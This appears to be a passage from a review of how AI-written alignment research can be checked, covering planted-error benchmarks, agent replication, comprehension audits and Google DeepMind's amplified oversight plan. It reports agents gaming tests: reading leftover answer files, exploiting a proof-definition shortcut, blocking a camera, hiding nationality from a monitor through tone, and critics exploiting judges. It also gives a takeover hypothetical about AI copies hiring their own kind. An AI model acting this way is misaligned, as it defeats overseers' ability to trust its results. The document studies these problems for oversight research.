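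Adding more models may help less than expected. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that nine AI judges from seven model families shared so many errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. The planted-error tests are more encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues found that six models together caught 83.3% of errors, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. In the astrophysics test, Zubeldia and colleagues' own review system and Claude Code caught the same citation and numerical errors hardly more often than expected by chance.

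Researchers can detect a blind spot shared by two critics by counting the planted errors that both miss. If each critic misses 30% of the errors and their mistakes are independent, both should miss the same error about 9% of the time. If they both miss the same 25% of the errors, the second critic catches few that the first missed.

### Style and generosity

AI reviewers can also favour text that resembles their own. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched papers by people. Human judges who compared the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps preferred the human-written paper 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33% of the time. Because these pairs were the most extreme, they probably exaggerate the usual disagreement between AI reviewers and human judges.

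*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully automated reviews gave papers higher ratings than people did, especially weak papers that people would have rejected. This held for papers written with and without AI help, and the study found no special leniency towards those written with it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also found that AI reviewers gave higher ratings than people did.

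*Style over Substance?* (2026) tested for a bias towards style by rewriting papers without changing their content, and found that wording can affect the outcome of a review. An AI agent trained to get high scores from such a reviewer could therefore raise them by changing its prose.

### Missing experiments

Critics may be worst at noticing what a paper leaves out. In the honesty experiment described earlier, the numbers and code are correct, but the agent never checks whether the model recognises the tests. CriticGPT and many later systems attach each comment to a quoted passage, and here there is no false sentence to quote.

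The benchmarks provide little evidence about whether critics can find flaws in experimental design. Only two of SPOT's 91 errors concern the set-up of an experiment, and Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and the adequacy of experiments because such judgements often lack a clear right answer. The new experiments run by ICML authors show that critics can suggest useful additions, but not how often they fail to suggest a crucial one. Researchers could measure that by removing an essential comparison, and every mention of it, from sound papers and checking whether critics ask for it.

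### Too many criticisms

Even a critic that finds the important flaw may surround it with so many minor or mistaken comments that readers miss it. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the best system made an average of about 16 comments on stronger papers and 22 on weaker ones. At that rate, someone would have to check about 16,000 comments for every 1,000 stronger papers. When the researchers offered the system to the public, about 41% of votes on its comments were negative, mostly because of false alarms and trivial complaints.

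Some models report errors in almost every paper they check. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), one model reported "clear errors" in over 90% of the articles in six journals. A large number of caught errors may also be weak evidence that a checker finds serious flaws. Automatic checks in *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system that writes papers, stopped 85 errors in five runs, but these included tables too wide for their column.

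Shortening an AI critic's list of criticisms can remove valid ones. One stage of the AAAI-26 system found 53% of the planted errors about a paper's significance, but only 45% appeared in the final review. Researchers should therefore count an error as found only if it appears in the final review. They should also record how long readers take to confirm it.

### Planting errors in a whole body of research

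These tests all examine one piece of work at a time. Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder exercise for automated alignment research. A red team would prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team of people, helped by AI agents, would try to find them. The researchers would record which errors escape, how serious they are, and which review methods work best.

For example, the red team might alter a scoring program that 40 of 200 studies use. Every number in those studies would still match its data file, so reviewers who read one paper at a time might find nothing wrong. A blue team that traced the studies back to their shared code would have a better chance of finding the change. Some blue teams should also receive an unaltered collection, to measure how many false alarms each method produces.

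The benchmarks described here test only parts of this exercise. None of them involved someone trying to hide a connected set of errors from a team of people and AI agents.

The exercise could also help researchers estimate how many genuine errors remain. Suppose the red team plants 20 errors, and the blue team finds 15 of them along with 30 genuine ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the blue team has also found three-quarters of the genuine errors, so there were 40 in total and 10 remain.

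That assumption may be too optimistic. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble spotting planted bugs than the natural ones in their test, but a person had already caught those natural bugs. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss. If the blue team had found only half of the genuine errors, 30 would remain instead of 10.

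## What can replication and independent review establish?

A critic works mostly from what a study reports, while someone who repeats the study produces new evidence. That evidence can reveal problems no reader would find, such as a reported number that the code never produced. But "replication" can mean several different checks, and a study can pass the easier ones even though its conclusion is wrong.

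### Four ways to check an experiment

In the hypothetical honesty experiment, an AI agent tested a new training method on 1,000 scenarios it had written, and measured a rise from 70% to 95% in the share of mistakes the model admits. The real improvement was about 5 percentage points, but the measured rise was larger because the trained model recognised most of the scenarios as tests. Another team could check the agent's result in four ways.

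The team could rerun the agent's code on the same scenarios to see whether the reported numbers came from the experiment. This would expose an agent that had made up the 95% or reported only the luckiest of many runs. In this case, the team would get about 95% again.

The team could rebuild the experiment from its written description, using new code. This catches programming errors and steps that the paper leaves out. Suppose the agent's scoring program had counted every apology as an admission. Rerunning the program would repeat the error, but a newly written program probably wouldn't. However, if the team followed the agent's template for writing scenarios, they would also copy the odd sentence that gives the tests away, and would still get about 95%.

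A replication team could test the finding on new models and data, for example by using mistakes that the model made in ordinary coding work or by trying the training method on another company's model. This catches findings that hold only for the original material. If the trained model admitted only about 75% of its mistakes in ordinary work, the team would know that the result had not carried over but might not know why. Perhaps coding mistakes are harder for the model to detect.

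Finally, the team could check whether the score measures honesty. Someone has to think of another explanation for the score, such as the model recognizing tests, and design a comparison that distinguishes it from honesty. The team could delete the unusual sentence from the 800 scenarios that contain it and change nothing else. If the model then admits 75% of its mistakes in those scenarios instead of all of them, most of the original gain came from recognizing tests. This check is the hardest to automate because the team can't learn from the agent's paper which comparison to make.

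Researchers don't agree on names for these checks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls a result repeatable if the same laboratory gets consistent measurements with the same method and equipment over a short period. It calls a result robust if the conclusion holds across a relevant range of conditions or ways of analysing the data. It suggests that most published biomedical results are repeatable, even though other scientists often struggle to reproduce them.

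### What replication revealed in psychology

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies with new participants. Only 36% of the results held up, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, compared with 61% in a similar project in experimental economics. Journals had accepted the original psychology studies after peer review, so reading them had not been enough to tell which results were reliable. One likely reason so many failed is that striking results are easier to publish, and some of them are due to luck.

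A failed replication does not prove that the original result was wrong, since the new participants may differ from the original ones. A successful replication may repeat an error in the original study. If a questionnaire meant to measure kindness instead measures how much people want to appear kind, it may produce the same misleading result every time.

Replication on this scale is rare because it is expensive and does little for a scientist's career. AI agents could make it much cheaper, at least for experiments that run entirely on computers, as many alignment experiments do.

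### How well AI agents replicate papers

Agents are now very good at rerunning code that is known to work. CORE-Bench tests this skill by giving an agent a paper's code and data with a short README file. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The best score on the hardest version rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent now solves all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and several others solve all but one.

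The correction was necessary because 15 of the original 45 tasks contained errors and 20 allowed shortcuts. In some of these, the agent could read the answer in a file left over from the researchers' own run instead of replicating the result. The agents also judged their own success poorly. In repeated runs they solved about 93% of the tasks but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Even so, in a small randomised trial with 20 papers, people who worked with an agent took less than half as long to reproduce the results.

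Rebuilding an experiment is much harder. In PaperBench, agents try to rebuild the experiments from 20 machine learning papers without the researchers' code, and they earn partial credit under a detailed marking scheme. In early 2025 the best agent scored 27% on a subset of the papers, compared with 41% for human researchers. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports 29.5% for GPT-5.5 on all 20 papers and 33.7% for the best system it tested, though it used a different AI grader.

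*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce one preselected number from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The original researchers had released everything needed for some papers, but for others the agent had to train the model or write the code itself. An AI auditor traced each number to the run that produced it and gave no credit for numbers copied from the paper.

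*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers 93 experiments, mostly in physics, chemistry, biology and robotics. The evaluators delete the agent's results, rerun its code from scratch without internet access, and grade only the output of that rerun.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench (corrected) | Code and data known to work | 100% of tasks |
| RECLAIM | Paper, code, data and trained model | 41% of papers |
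| RECLAIM | Paper, code and data | 27% of papers |
| RECLAIM | Paper and data | 15% of papers |
| PaperBench | Paper without the researchers' code | 33.7% average credit |
| PaperBenchX | Paper and scientific software | 14% of tasks in full, 59.1% average credit |

RECLAIM's scores probably understate what agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most of those agents stopped early. Their most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. PaperBenchX included newer models, and GPT-6 Astra did best. Agents often built and ran a plausible simulation but did not show that it supported the paper's claim.

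At these success rates, an agent's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence that the paper is wrong. Suppose 80% of papers report correct numbers, and an agent reproduces 41% of those papers and 5% of the others. When it succeeds, there is a 97% chance that the paper's number is correct. When it fails, the chance that the number is wrong rises only from 20% to 29%, because most failures are caused by the agent rather than by errors in the paper.

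Developers can also train agents to replicate research. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed results figures from well-known papers and gave agents an hour to recreate each one, usually with a smaller version of the experiment. They trained a fairly small model, Faraday, which directs GPT-5.5 to write the code. Faraday outperformed both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of tasks from other sciences. However, the judge that scored the attempts was also based on GPT-5.5, so it might overlook errors in code that the same model had written. Falck and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the judge's scores with 117 rankings from 20 human experts.

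Other projects involve the social sciences. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents rebuilt the analyses in 48 papers from the papers' descriptions of them, and the agents' results pointed in the same direction as the originals more than 85% of the time. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) has 39 claims for agents to test on new data. It doesn't supply the data, so it also tests whether agents can find suitable data.

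### Who replicates AI-written research?

Almost all of these tests use papers written by people. Evaluators of AI-written papers usually only read them. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that such a review does not check whether the reported results hold, and that its verdict can depend heavily on the reviewer. For one automated system, the share of papers judged comparable to human work ranged from about 14% to 82%, depending on which AI model judged them.

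In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave six automated research systems the questions and planned experiments from eight award-winning papers. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, and an automated review accepted ten. Human experts then reviewed those ten, and 59% of their reviews reported made-up or unsupported claims. The systems used older models such as GPT-4o, so the rate may be lower now. Nobody reran the experiments, so the study cannot show how many of the remaining claims were true.

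Anthropic's trial of an AI-discovered training method on Claude Sonnet 4 comes closer to a replication, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The trial was useful because it changed the model, the data and the training system together. However, it wasn't independent, because Anthropic also ran the original experiment.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a stronger kind of confirmation in mathematics. In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model proved that more than 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie where the hypothesis predicts, compared with about 42% in the best earlier result. The proof passed a computer check, and a later proof reached the same figure by a different method.

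Even when a computer has checked a proof, someone needs to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. In one project, AI agents got 34 of 71 proof tasks accepted by exploiting a shortcut in a definition. The proofs were valid but did not establish the intended claims. The honesty experiment has the same type of error, since its score is accurate but measures the wrong thing.

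### Copies of one model

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike suggests a way to make up for AI models' poor judgement about which experiments are worth running. The models could try lots of things, people could filter the findings, and the models could then replicate the most interesting ones many times.

Having copies of the same AI repeat an experiment would remove many errors caused by chance. For example, some of the agents studied by Chen and colleagues resubmitted unchanged methods to try to get a lucky score, and repeated runs would expose such scores. Repetition is much less effective against errors that the copies share.

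Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work, and they correctly identify 80 of those. Of the 900 that don't work, 20 appear to succeed because the agents' measure is faulty, and another 44 appear to succeed by chance. The agents now have 144 promising results, of which 64 are wrong. Copies of the same model then repeat all 144 experiments with the same measure. They confirm about 64 of the ideas that work, two of the 44 that succeeded by chance, and all 20 that depend on the faulty measure. The share of wrong results falls from 44% to 26%. More repetition would remove the remaining chance results but not the 20 caused by the faulty measure.

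Choosing the most interesting findings could even favour faulty measures. In the honesty experiment, the misleading figure is a 25-point improvement, which is more interesting than the 5-point one.

A reader of Leike's post objected more broadly that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another's work, and that a field relying on one model, or a few similar ones, would lose much of this protection.

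A replication can be independent of the original in several ways, each of which helps with different errors:

- Another company's model may not repeat the first model's habits, such as ending most scenarios with the same sentence. But models from different companies also share many errors, as the forecasting experiments with GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini showed.
- New data can reveal that a result came from quirks in the original scenarios.
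- A different team may question assumptions that the first team took for granted. It needs its own access to the model, and should have nothing to gain from a particular answer.
- A different method can test the same conclusion without the same measure. For example, researchers could use interpretability tools to look for signs that the model recognises a test.

When a second company's agent reruns the original code on the original scenarios, only the agent is independent. If the measure is faulty, the rerun will probably still confirm the result. But if a team changes everything at once and gets a different result, it may not be able to tell why. Researchers can start with a replication that changes a lot, then change one thing at a time if the replication fails.

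The "shadow evaluations" by Kirgis and colleagues are an example of independent human review. The reviewers had not helped to produce the agents' work, and they knew the problems unusually well because they had already studied the same questions. But they may have favoured the approach they had chosen themselves, so adding a reviewer from outside the project would make the judgement more independent.

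### How much AI research is there to check?

AI developers are producing more research than people can easily review. Their figures measure different things:

- Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes. This means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work.
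- OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23% in March.
- At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, according to an October 2026 report by the news site Decrypt.

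Google DeepMind's figure shows that people are still involved in most changes, but not how well they understand those changes. With OpenAI's, people still have to work out which tasks the agents failed. If a researcher gives agents 40 three-hour tasks in a day and spends 20 minutes checking each result, the checking takes more than 13 hours. The researcher has to delegate less, check less carefully, or let other AI systems do some of the checking.

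*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes such a backlog. Two researchers asked groups of agents to make progress in several fields of theoretical and physical science, without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced more than the researchers thought they could review in several months. A new agent with no memory of the work reviewed each result. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked themselves, but they could not vouch for the rest.

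Some researchers already read very little of what AI systems write. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### Comprehension audits

Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield propose testing whether the people who approve AI-written work understand it. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research or engineering, such as a finished experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains its models. They then question whoever directed the work and accepted the result, who must answer even if AI agents did all of it.

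The audit resembles a thesis defence. The auditors study the work beforehand, then hold a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. The staff may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must explain in depth the design, the code and the decisions they made. They need a good general grasp of the findings, but don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody knows. For each important point, at least one staff member must be able to answer questions.

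If the group fails, it stops developing that work until it has filled the gaps in its understanding. The company also has to pause all releases, including internal ones, of any system that depends on the work. A group that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems and has to withdraw affected releases.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits, so auditors would also look for warning signs such as very little human review.

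Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was usually somewhat lower for changes with signs of AI use, and much lower for changes from accounts that submit large numbers of them automatically.

By June 2026, the number of review comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes that used AI and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. Someone who submits 2.8 times as much code and gets 46% as many comments per line still gets roughly 30% more comments in total. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before but spreading their attention over much more code. Open-source projects may also differ from leading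 AI companies, whose internal review records are private.

The proposal has several weaknesses. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail its staff. Staff may cram for the meeting, although short notice and unpredictable questions would make this harder. People may take the blame for systems that nobody could fully understand, so Bodkin and colleagues want companies to promise that a failed audit won't affect anyone's performance review. Competing companies would also have a reason to weaken the audits, since a failure can delay a release.

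Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time.

A successful audit would not show that a conclusion is right. Under the proposed marking scheme, errors of scientific judgement do not count as failures of understanding, though auditors should mention them in their recommendations. A researcher could explain every part of the honesty experiment, pass the audit and still wrongly believe the model admits 95% of its mistakes. The audit meeting would help most if an auditor asked how the researcher knew the model had not recognised the tests.

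### Compactification

Audits and replications are easier when there is less to check. Bowkis and colleagues propose compactification, which would replace a large body of research with a few new studies. Each would be a complete piece of research with its own evidence, so people could check it without relying on a summary.

Suppose an AI agent condenses 200 studies of honesty training into five new experiments. Its score depends on how well a second agent, which has read only the reports on those five experiments, predicts the conclusions of the original 200 studies.

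A fair score would have to account for what the second agent already knew. If it could predict 120 of the 200 conclusions before reading anything and 150 afterwards, the new studies helped with only 30. The second agent should also run on a different model, because otherwise the first agent might learn to write reports that a copy of itself can interpret but people cannot.

People could then apply all four checks to the five studies, which would be impractical for 200. They could rerun each study, rebuild it, try it on another model, and look for other explanations. They could also keep up with the research as a whole more easily.

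Because the score rewards agreement with the original research, it may discourage the most valuable kind of new study. Suppose all 200 studies used scenarios the models could recognise as tests, and one of the five new experiments removes the clues that revealed this and finds almost no improvement in honesty. The second agent might then wrongly predict that the original studies had also found little improvement, and the first agent would lose marks for exposing the flaw. Developers could avoid this by rewarding well-supported contradictions separately, but someone would have to judge which contradictions were well supported.

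## What is Google DeepMind's plan for amplified oversight?

Google DeepMind plans to have AI systems help people judge work that people could not judge alone, and to train new AI systems on the resulting judgements. It calls this amplified oversight because "scalable oversight" can also mean checking a very large number of outputs. The plan is mainly meant to train safe AI systems, but the company also expects AI systems to eventually do most safety research.

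### The goal and its place in the plan

The fullest account of the plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), which describes how to prevent severe harm from AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The goal of amplified oversight is to make a person's feedback on an AI system's output as good as it would be if the person understood all the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit.

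Google DeepMind gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would take a very long time to check. A second AI system, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a few suspicious lines, and a lawyer could quickly decide whether they are a problem.

Shah and colleagues think training can go wrong in two ways, and amplified oversight addresses only the first. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, for example because a rater misses a flaw. A system can also learn the wrong goal from correct feedback, and act on it only in unfamiliar situations. For this second problem, they propose robust training, in which developers search for unusual inputs that make the system misbehave and train it on those too.

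Google DeepMind expects some misalignment to get past both methods, so it also plans a second line of defence, which it designs on the assumption that the model cannot be trusted. The company would limit what the model can access and monitor what it does. A monitor that uses few resources would check everything and pass suspicious cases to a more resource-intensive one, which could use amplified oversight. A later roadmap for this second line treats AI agents as potential rogue insiders, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026).

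People can't judge every output during training, so AI would do most of the judging. Shah and colleagues suggest using the previous generation of AI, which developers have already aligned, to judge the next. A misaligned judge might deliberately overlook bad behaviour. To catch this, developers could give it real examples with small faults added and see whether it reports them, but this test fails if the judge can tell which faults are artificial.

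### Why people would need help

The plan assumes that AI capabilities will not stop at the human level. Shah and colleagues point out that AI already exceeds that level in some areas. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, compared with a human record of 2882, which gives the program an expected score of about 99% against the best player in history. They also found no principled reason why progress would stop once AI systems matched the most capable people.

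They also think progress could accelerate as AI systems do more AI research. If a 10% improvement in AI software lets AI systems improve it by more than 10% in the next round, progress speeds up, and if by less, it slows down. The economists they cite disagree widely about the effects of AI. One predicted that it would add no more than 0.9% to US economic output over ten years, while two others gave even odds of roughly tenfold faster growth by the end of the century.

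Shah and colleagues also assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly without a large increase in computing power or research effort. This would make the task easier, because developers could test their methods on each generation of models and fix problems before the next. But if research effort grows very fast, they might have only weeks or months to do so.

### What the paper says about automating safety research

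Shah and colleagues contrast their approach with OpenAI's 2022 plan. They agree that AI systems should do alignment research when feasible, but see this as a way to speed the research up, "rather than as the primary aim". They add that developers could adapt DeepMind's approach to build an AI safety researcher.

Google DeepMind still expect a great deal of automation. AI tools would assist researchers at first and then take over increasingly complex tasks. Eventually, they believe, AI systems will have to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor" in AI safety, because people could not otherwise keep up with advancing capabilities. They expect risk to be higher during this transition, when people will have to make decisions quickly. It would also become more important for people to verify safety research efficiently, and amplified oversight is one method Google DeepMind would use for this.

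In an online discussion, Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, disputed the common claim that every AI company's safety plan is to have AI systems do its "alignment homework". He compared using AI systems as researchers to hiring people, arguing that hiring gets more work done but nobody would describe their safety plan as "hire people and have them do the work". He acknowledged that a manager who is bad at evaluating work might hire someone whose work only looks good, and thought this risk was more severe with AI.

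Shah also anticipated the argument that automation is the plan in practice because nothing else in the paper could work for very powerful AI. He answered that this would be the critic's belief, not the company's. He thought amplified oversight and interpretability could both work for much more capable systems.

The paper supports Shah's description of its main aim, which was never to automate safety research. Automated safety research is one of its background assumptions, and its proposals for dealing with misalignment do not depend on it. But if AI systems do end up doing most safety research, the company will need people to be able to judge that research.

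Another participant extended the hiring analogy to ten thousand copies of one employee who thinks 50 times faster than everyone else. If the organisation put some of them in charge of hiring and they were a bad choice, they might hire more people like themselves and gradually take over. Shah doubted that the extra speed would matter much more than having a very large staff, and noted that companies already cope with employees who flatter managers and hide poor work. But he agreed that current models' behaviour offers little reassurance that future ones won't scheme, because current models are not yet capable enough.

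### Methods and open problems

The methods in the paper include human feedback, AI critiques, debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. Shah and colleagues planned to concentrate on debate. Its theory lets researchers study some of the problems before superhuman systems exist, and language models can now take part in experiments. Shah's team was more hopeful about improving people's judgements than about weak-to-strong methods, which require controlling how a model generalizes from poor judgements.

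They also describe a refinement called cross-examination, which makes it harder for a debater to contradict itself undetected. Suppose a debater says that a dataset contains no duplicates when this helps its case, but would say the opposite in a different line of argument. Its opponent can erase the debater's memory of the debate so far and ask whether the dataset contains duplicates. The debater then has no information about which answer would help its case, and it is penalised if its answer contradicts what it said before.

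Shah and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems:

- A dishonest debater can hide a flaw among many hard subquestions. The company's prover-estimator debate is a partial answer to this.
- Debate may help only judges who are already above some minimum level of ability, and people may fall below it.
- People may prefer longer answers, or answers that agree with their own views. Developers could try to model such biases and correct for them.
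- An AI system may have good reasons that it can't put into words, such as a pattern learned from a huge amount of data.
- Experiments can only imitate the gap between people and superhuman AI. Hiding information from judges leaves their ability to reason intact, while a much weaker AI judge may reason too poorly to follow the debate at all.

When the team announced the paper online, one reader objected that debate seems to assume the debaters already want to find the truth. A co-author replied that the rules are supposed to make honesty the winning strategy, so debaters need to be capable but don't need to be well-meaning. He conceded that training may not find the strategy the theory predicts. In the company's later debate experiment, the AI critic learned to exploit the judge, which confirmed that this problem is real.

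The same reader expected each model to be at most as well aligned as the older model that judged it. The author thought a model could turn out better or worse aligned than its judge, because more capable models are better at finding situations in which a model would misbehave, which helps developers train its successor. Neither offered evidence. Much of their disagreement was about whether human feedback works on current models. The reader thought it only covers up problems, because people can still get models to break their rules fairly easily, while the author thought it works.

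Another reader liked the plan but doubted that the company's leaders would accept even moderately costly safety measures.

### Helping people check facts

Google DeepMind tested ways of combining human and AI judgement on a task that people already find hard. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the company's AI model. People recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared these judgements with those of high-quality raters.

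They also built an AI rater that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It assessed each sentence 50 times, using the most common verdict as its answer and the share of attempts that reached that verdict as its confidence.

The AI rater was more accurate than people overall, but less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. The researchers therefore gave those sentences to people and left the rest to the AI.

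| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

To find out what help to give people, Jain and colleagues showed nine groups different parts of the AI rater's work and gave a tenth group no help. On the uncertain sentences, only the search results and selected quotations, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not reduce accuracy.

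People who also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were even more accurate when the AI was right (84%). But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, because they trusted it too much. Another group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, as in a very short debate. This did not cause overtrust or improve accuracy. The arguments were long, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

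Some of the improvement to 91.3% may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the accuracy of individuals without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced their accuracy on the uncertain sentences. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably inflates the result slightly.

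People reviewing AI-written research could use the same approach by looking at the relevant data and code before seeing an AI critic's verdict. Dividing the work between people and AI would be harder because the AI's confidence has to be a good guide to its accuracy, and developers can check that only on questions with known answers.

### Approving plans in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove one reason for an AI agent to behave badly in ways the overseer would miss, whereas most work on amplified oversight tries to make the overseer better at spotting bad behaviour. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

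In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose whatever leads to the highest total reward over a whole task. It may therefore learn to do something early on that makes a later test easier to pass. With MONA, training judges each step only by its immediate reward and by an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards
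- MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

Consider an agent that carries out the honesty experiment from earlier sections. It first writes test scenarios and then trains a model, and it earns a reward for the measured improvement in honesty. It could write varied, realistic scenarios, or it could end most of them with the same odd sentence, which would help the model recognise the test. The overseer finds the odd sentence slightly clumsy but does not realise what it does. With invented numbers, the agent's first step would score as follows:

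| Scenarios | Overseer's approval | Later reward | Score in ordinary training | Score with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and realistic | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Same odd sentence | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to use the odd sentence. MONA teaches it to write realistic scenarios, even though the overseer never discovers the trick. But this protection depends on the approval scores, so if the overseer liked the odd sentence and gave it 0.9, MONA would favour it too.

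Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three simple settings. In one, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. After ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but very easy to pass, and its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. In another setting, a simulated agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera watching the hole so it could earn the reward twice, but training with MONA did not.

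In the third, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision. After ordinary training, the model hinted at nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. An AI monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the summaries. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions.

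The monitor may not have caused the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used hints. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The overseer's approval must not depend on how a plan turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hints came back. This restriction could hinder research, where surprising ideas are often valuable, because an agent would get no extra approval for an experiment that looked pointless in advance but turned out to be revealing. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn a move like the famous one by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to top players and was recognised as brilliant only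 after the game.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. The programming agent could still write a program that just lists the expected test answers. Developers therefore have to divide work into steps small enough for people to judge, which may be difficult for tasks like interpreting a large set of results. Farquhar and colleagues consider better monitoring sufficient for current systems and do not recommend MONA for them.

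### The 2026 update

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that most of Google DeepMind's effort on amplified oversight was going into debate experiments that the company had not yet published.

The wider team had also changed direction. It used to avoid working on Gemini's immediate problems, which took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now has a research area called Deep Alignment, which works with the Gemini teams to improve the company's actual models. Shah and Farquhar think progress on aligning today's models will probably carry over to future systems that could greatly accelerate AI research, because the two are similar enough. They also want to be prepared in case Gemini models themselves soon drive AI research, which would make aligning those particular models important. They mean AI research in general and do not say that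 Gemini will take over alignment research.

Kenton and colleagues published some of the debate work, their experiment on maths problems, in August 2026. A smaller, existing Gemini model judged a more capable one during training, which resembles the plan to have each generation of AI judge the next. Debate reduced reward hacking when the researchers instructed the debaters to behave badly. But the word limit that stopped the critic from exploiting the judge also left the critic less room to explain complicated objections. This could matter more for open-ended research than for maths, and Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research among the tasks that most need methods like debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October, likewise describes debate training as promising but the exploitation of judges as an open problem.

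## How do Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute connect the two programs?

Google DeepMind treats automated safety research as a way to speed up a plan that does not depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both developing AI systems to do research and hope to use them on alignment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studies when people could rely on research done by such systems, and it funds outside work on oversight. It does not build the systems itself.

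### Anthropic's plan

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, gave his own view of what a company like his needs to do. His plan centers on the arrival of AI that could replace people in any remote job, including AI research. Before then, people have to align the first such systems well enough to use them, and take precautions in case the alignment is flawed. In the next stage, which Bowman titled "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", AI systems would do most of the remaining safety research, in preparation for systems far more capable than people.

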